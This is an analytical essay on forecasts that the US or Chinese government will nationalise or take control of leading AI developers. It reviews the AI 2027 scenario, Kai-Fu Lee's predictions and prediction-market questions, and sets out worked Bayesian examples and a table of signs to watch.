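*AI 2027* tells a more detailed story and dates each stage. In the first half, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, China's leader commits to a big AI push in mid-2026 and starts to nationalise AI research. Companies immediately begin sharing information, and within a year the best researchers merge into a group led by the fictional company "DeepCent". The government builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group uses nearly half of China's AI computing power, and more than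 80 per cent of new chips go to Tianwan.

Nothing on this scale was visible by December 2026. China's developers were still separate companies, some of them selling shares or planning to, and its leaders had not announced a central AGI programme. The companies could have secretly agreed to share information, but the largest data centre in the country would be hard to hide. The scenario was closer on resources. It put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 12 per cent, which matches ChinaTalk's broad estimate but is more than double Epoch AI's narrower one.

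The American government in AI 2027 is more cautious than the Chinese one. In February 2027 an official suggests nationalising "OpenBrain", the invented leading company, but the president decides against it. By August the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The government combines the leading American projects in only one of the scenario's two endings. The absence of an American takeover in 2026 therefore should not count as a failed prediction.

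AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the group's own forecasts and finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The grades do not cover Chinese centralisation or an American takeover, because the scenario put those after 2025. The scenario had the leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead looked more like 0 to 2 months. With a lead that small, a government hoping to win by taking over the leading company would gain very little time.

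The 65 per cent figure can also be used to estimate how long to wait before calling the Chinese forecast wrong rather than early. The scenario came out in April 2025, about 15 months before the predicted start of nationalisation. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, those 15 months become 23, which moves the start to about March 2027. Later in 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent, which moves the date to between September 2026 and January 2027. This adjustment assumes that Chinese leaders respond to progress in AI, as they do in the scenario. If they have not begun nationalisation by the spring of 2027, slower AI progress will no longer be a good explanation for the delay.

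Loose wording can also make a forecast look better than it was. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the scenario predicted "something like the fight over Fable". In the scenario, the government does tighten its control over a leading company, but mainly by adding security requirements to a contract and restricting the company's internet connections. In 2026, officials instead restricted public access to a released model. The scenario got the general direction right, and whether that counts as a successful prediction depends on how loosely one reads "something like".

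Kai-Fu Lee's forecast is older and is about companies rather than a state or AGI. Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, divided AI into four kinds in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) and estimated how China and the United States would compare in each five years later. He expected China to lead by 60–40 in internet services and by 80–20 in "perception AI", which includes face and speech recognition. He expected the United States to lead by 70–30 in business software, and the two countries to be equal in autonomous machines such as driverless cars. He did not define what the ratios measured, so nobody can check them.

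Lee's reasoning is easier to test. He thought AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which plentiful data, hungry entrepreneurs and government support would matter more than elite researchers. He warned that another breakthrough as large as deep learning, the method behind modern AI, could return the advantage to the United States, but he thought one was unlikely to come from the big companies soon. Large language models were close to the breakthrough he had warned about, and in 2023 Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. So he was wrong about what would come next, but Chinese developers then closed most of the gap within a few years, which fits his view that they are very good at building on known ideas.

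### Current forecasts

The available forecasts cover parts of the claim that a state will win, and none of those below covers all of it.

| Question | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030? (Manifold) | January 2025 | 42% |
| Will OpenAI be nationalized or have the Defense Production Act applied to it by mid-2030? (Manifold) | January 2025 | 32% |
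| Will the US or UK nationalize any frontier AI lab by 2035? (Manifold) | January 2025 | 44% |
| Will the US government own at least 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta or xAI by 2026? (Manifold) | December 2025 | 10% |
| Will the US government take any stake in Anthropic by January 2027? (FutureSearch) | June 2026 | 20% |
| Will a Chinese model score 160 or more on Epoch AI's capabilities index by March 2027? (Sentinel) | 2026 | 73% |

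The three nationalisation numbers are almost two years old and hard to reconcile. A takeover by either of two countries by 2035 should be clearly more likely than one by the United States alone by 2030, but the prices differ by only two points. The questions may have used different definitions, or too few people may have been betting to correct the prices. The Cairo Review judged more recently, in mid-2026, that the United States was "not close to formal nationalization", but this describes the situation at the time and gives no probability for 2030.

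The questions about shares are weaker tests of control than they seem. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* leaves unclear how to treat complicated forms of ownership, and would not count a government that invested in a fund holding the shares. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, asked about any stake above zero. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a federal fund could in principle meet that condition by buying a few, without gaining any say over the company.

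Sentinel, a group of forecasters, gives a range of 65 to 80 per cent around its estimate for China. It chose a score of 160 to represent a model as good as Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 was already public in June 2026, so a Chinese model that reached that score in March 2027 would be about nine months behind. The forecast therefore supports the view that China will stay fairly close, but it doesn't predict that China will lead, because American companies will also have improved their models by March.

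Participants in the IAPS workshop discussed the American government's role more directly. According to a July 2025 Washington Examiner article by Sebastien Laye, they concluded that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible and was unlikely given the administration's view of government. Laye's account is secondhand, and he himself wanted a looser partnership between government and companies. It still shows that a group of forecasters and policy experts could accept that advanced AI might be near without expecting the state to build it.

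### What to watch

How much an event should change these estimates depends mainly on how much more likely it would be if a state were taking over than if it were not. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that Beijing is taking control of China's leading developers. If it is, there is a 60 per cent chance that they stop publishing their models' weights, and if it isn't, a 30 per cent chance. If they do stop, the estimate should rise from 10 to 18 per cent. Now suppose instead that Beijing orders two leading developers to merge. If the chance of that is 40 per cent during a takeover and 2 per cent otherwise, the estimate should rise from 10 to 69 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two results is realistic.

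The weaker signs usually have several other explanations. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes scenarios in which Beijing introduces stricter licences because it fears models that are good at hacking, or shares its strongest models only with important organisations. Either policy could end open releases even if Beijing were not running the research. American companies might also hide their best models out of caution. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such delays could make China appear to catch up even if Chinese progress had not changed.

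A government might also take over an AI company for reasons that have little to do with winning the race. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for public ownership if investors turn away from the two companies. A government that acted for this reason would own a leading developer, but it might be rescuing a failing business rather than racing China.

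| Observation | Change in confidence | Premise it bears on | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government merges leading laboratories | Large rise for that state | State control | Rescue of companies that have run out of money |
| A government commandeers most advanced chips for one project | Large rise for that state | State control and arriving first | Rationing during a war or shortage |
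| Leading researchers stop publishing | Small rise | State control and a lasting lead | Commercial secrecy, or fear of misuse |
| Chinese developers stop releasing open weights | Small rise for China | State control and a lasting lead | Licences for dangerous models, or a wish to charge users |
| China's lag grows well beyond a year | Rise for the United States if Washington controls the leader, fall for China | Arriving first and a lasting lead | Chinese companies hold back their best models, or new tests favour American ones |
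| China's lag shrinks to almost nothing | Rise for China arriving first, fall for either country keeping a long lead | Arriving first and a lasting lead | Distillation, training for the tests, or American delays |
| A government buys a small stake in a developer | Almost none | State control | A wish to share the profits |
| The leading companies remain separate and independent through 2028 | Fall, especially for Aschenbrenner's forecast | State control | Officials are waiting for a crisis |
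| Both governments admit inspectors to their largest data centres | Fall | Use of a lead to dominate | One of them has a hidden project elsewhere |

Signs in different rows can have the same cause. If a new security law makes Chinese researchers stop publishing and also ends open releases, counting these as two independent signs would exaggerate the evidence. In the example above, a second sign as strong as the end of open releases would raise the estimate from 18 to 31 per cent if it were independent, but the estimate should stay close to 18 per cent if one law caused both.

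Share prices offer another check, because investors could lose a lot if the state seized a company. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during their dispute, a market on the company's future value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Investors apparently expected Anthropic to survive the dispute, partly because it seemed likely to win on appeal. A fall that lasted for months after a government order would be better evidence that the state was taking control, unless shares in other AI companies had also fallen.
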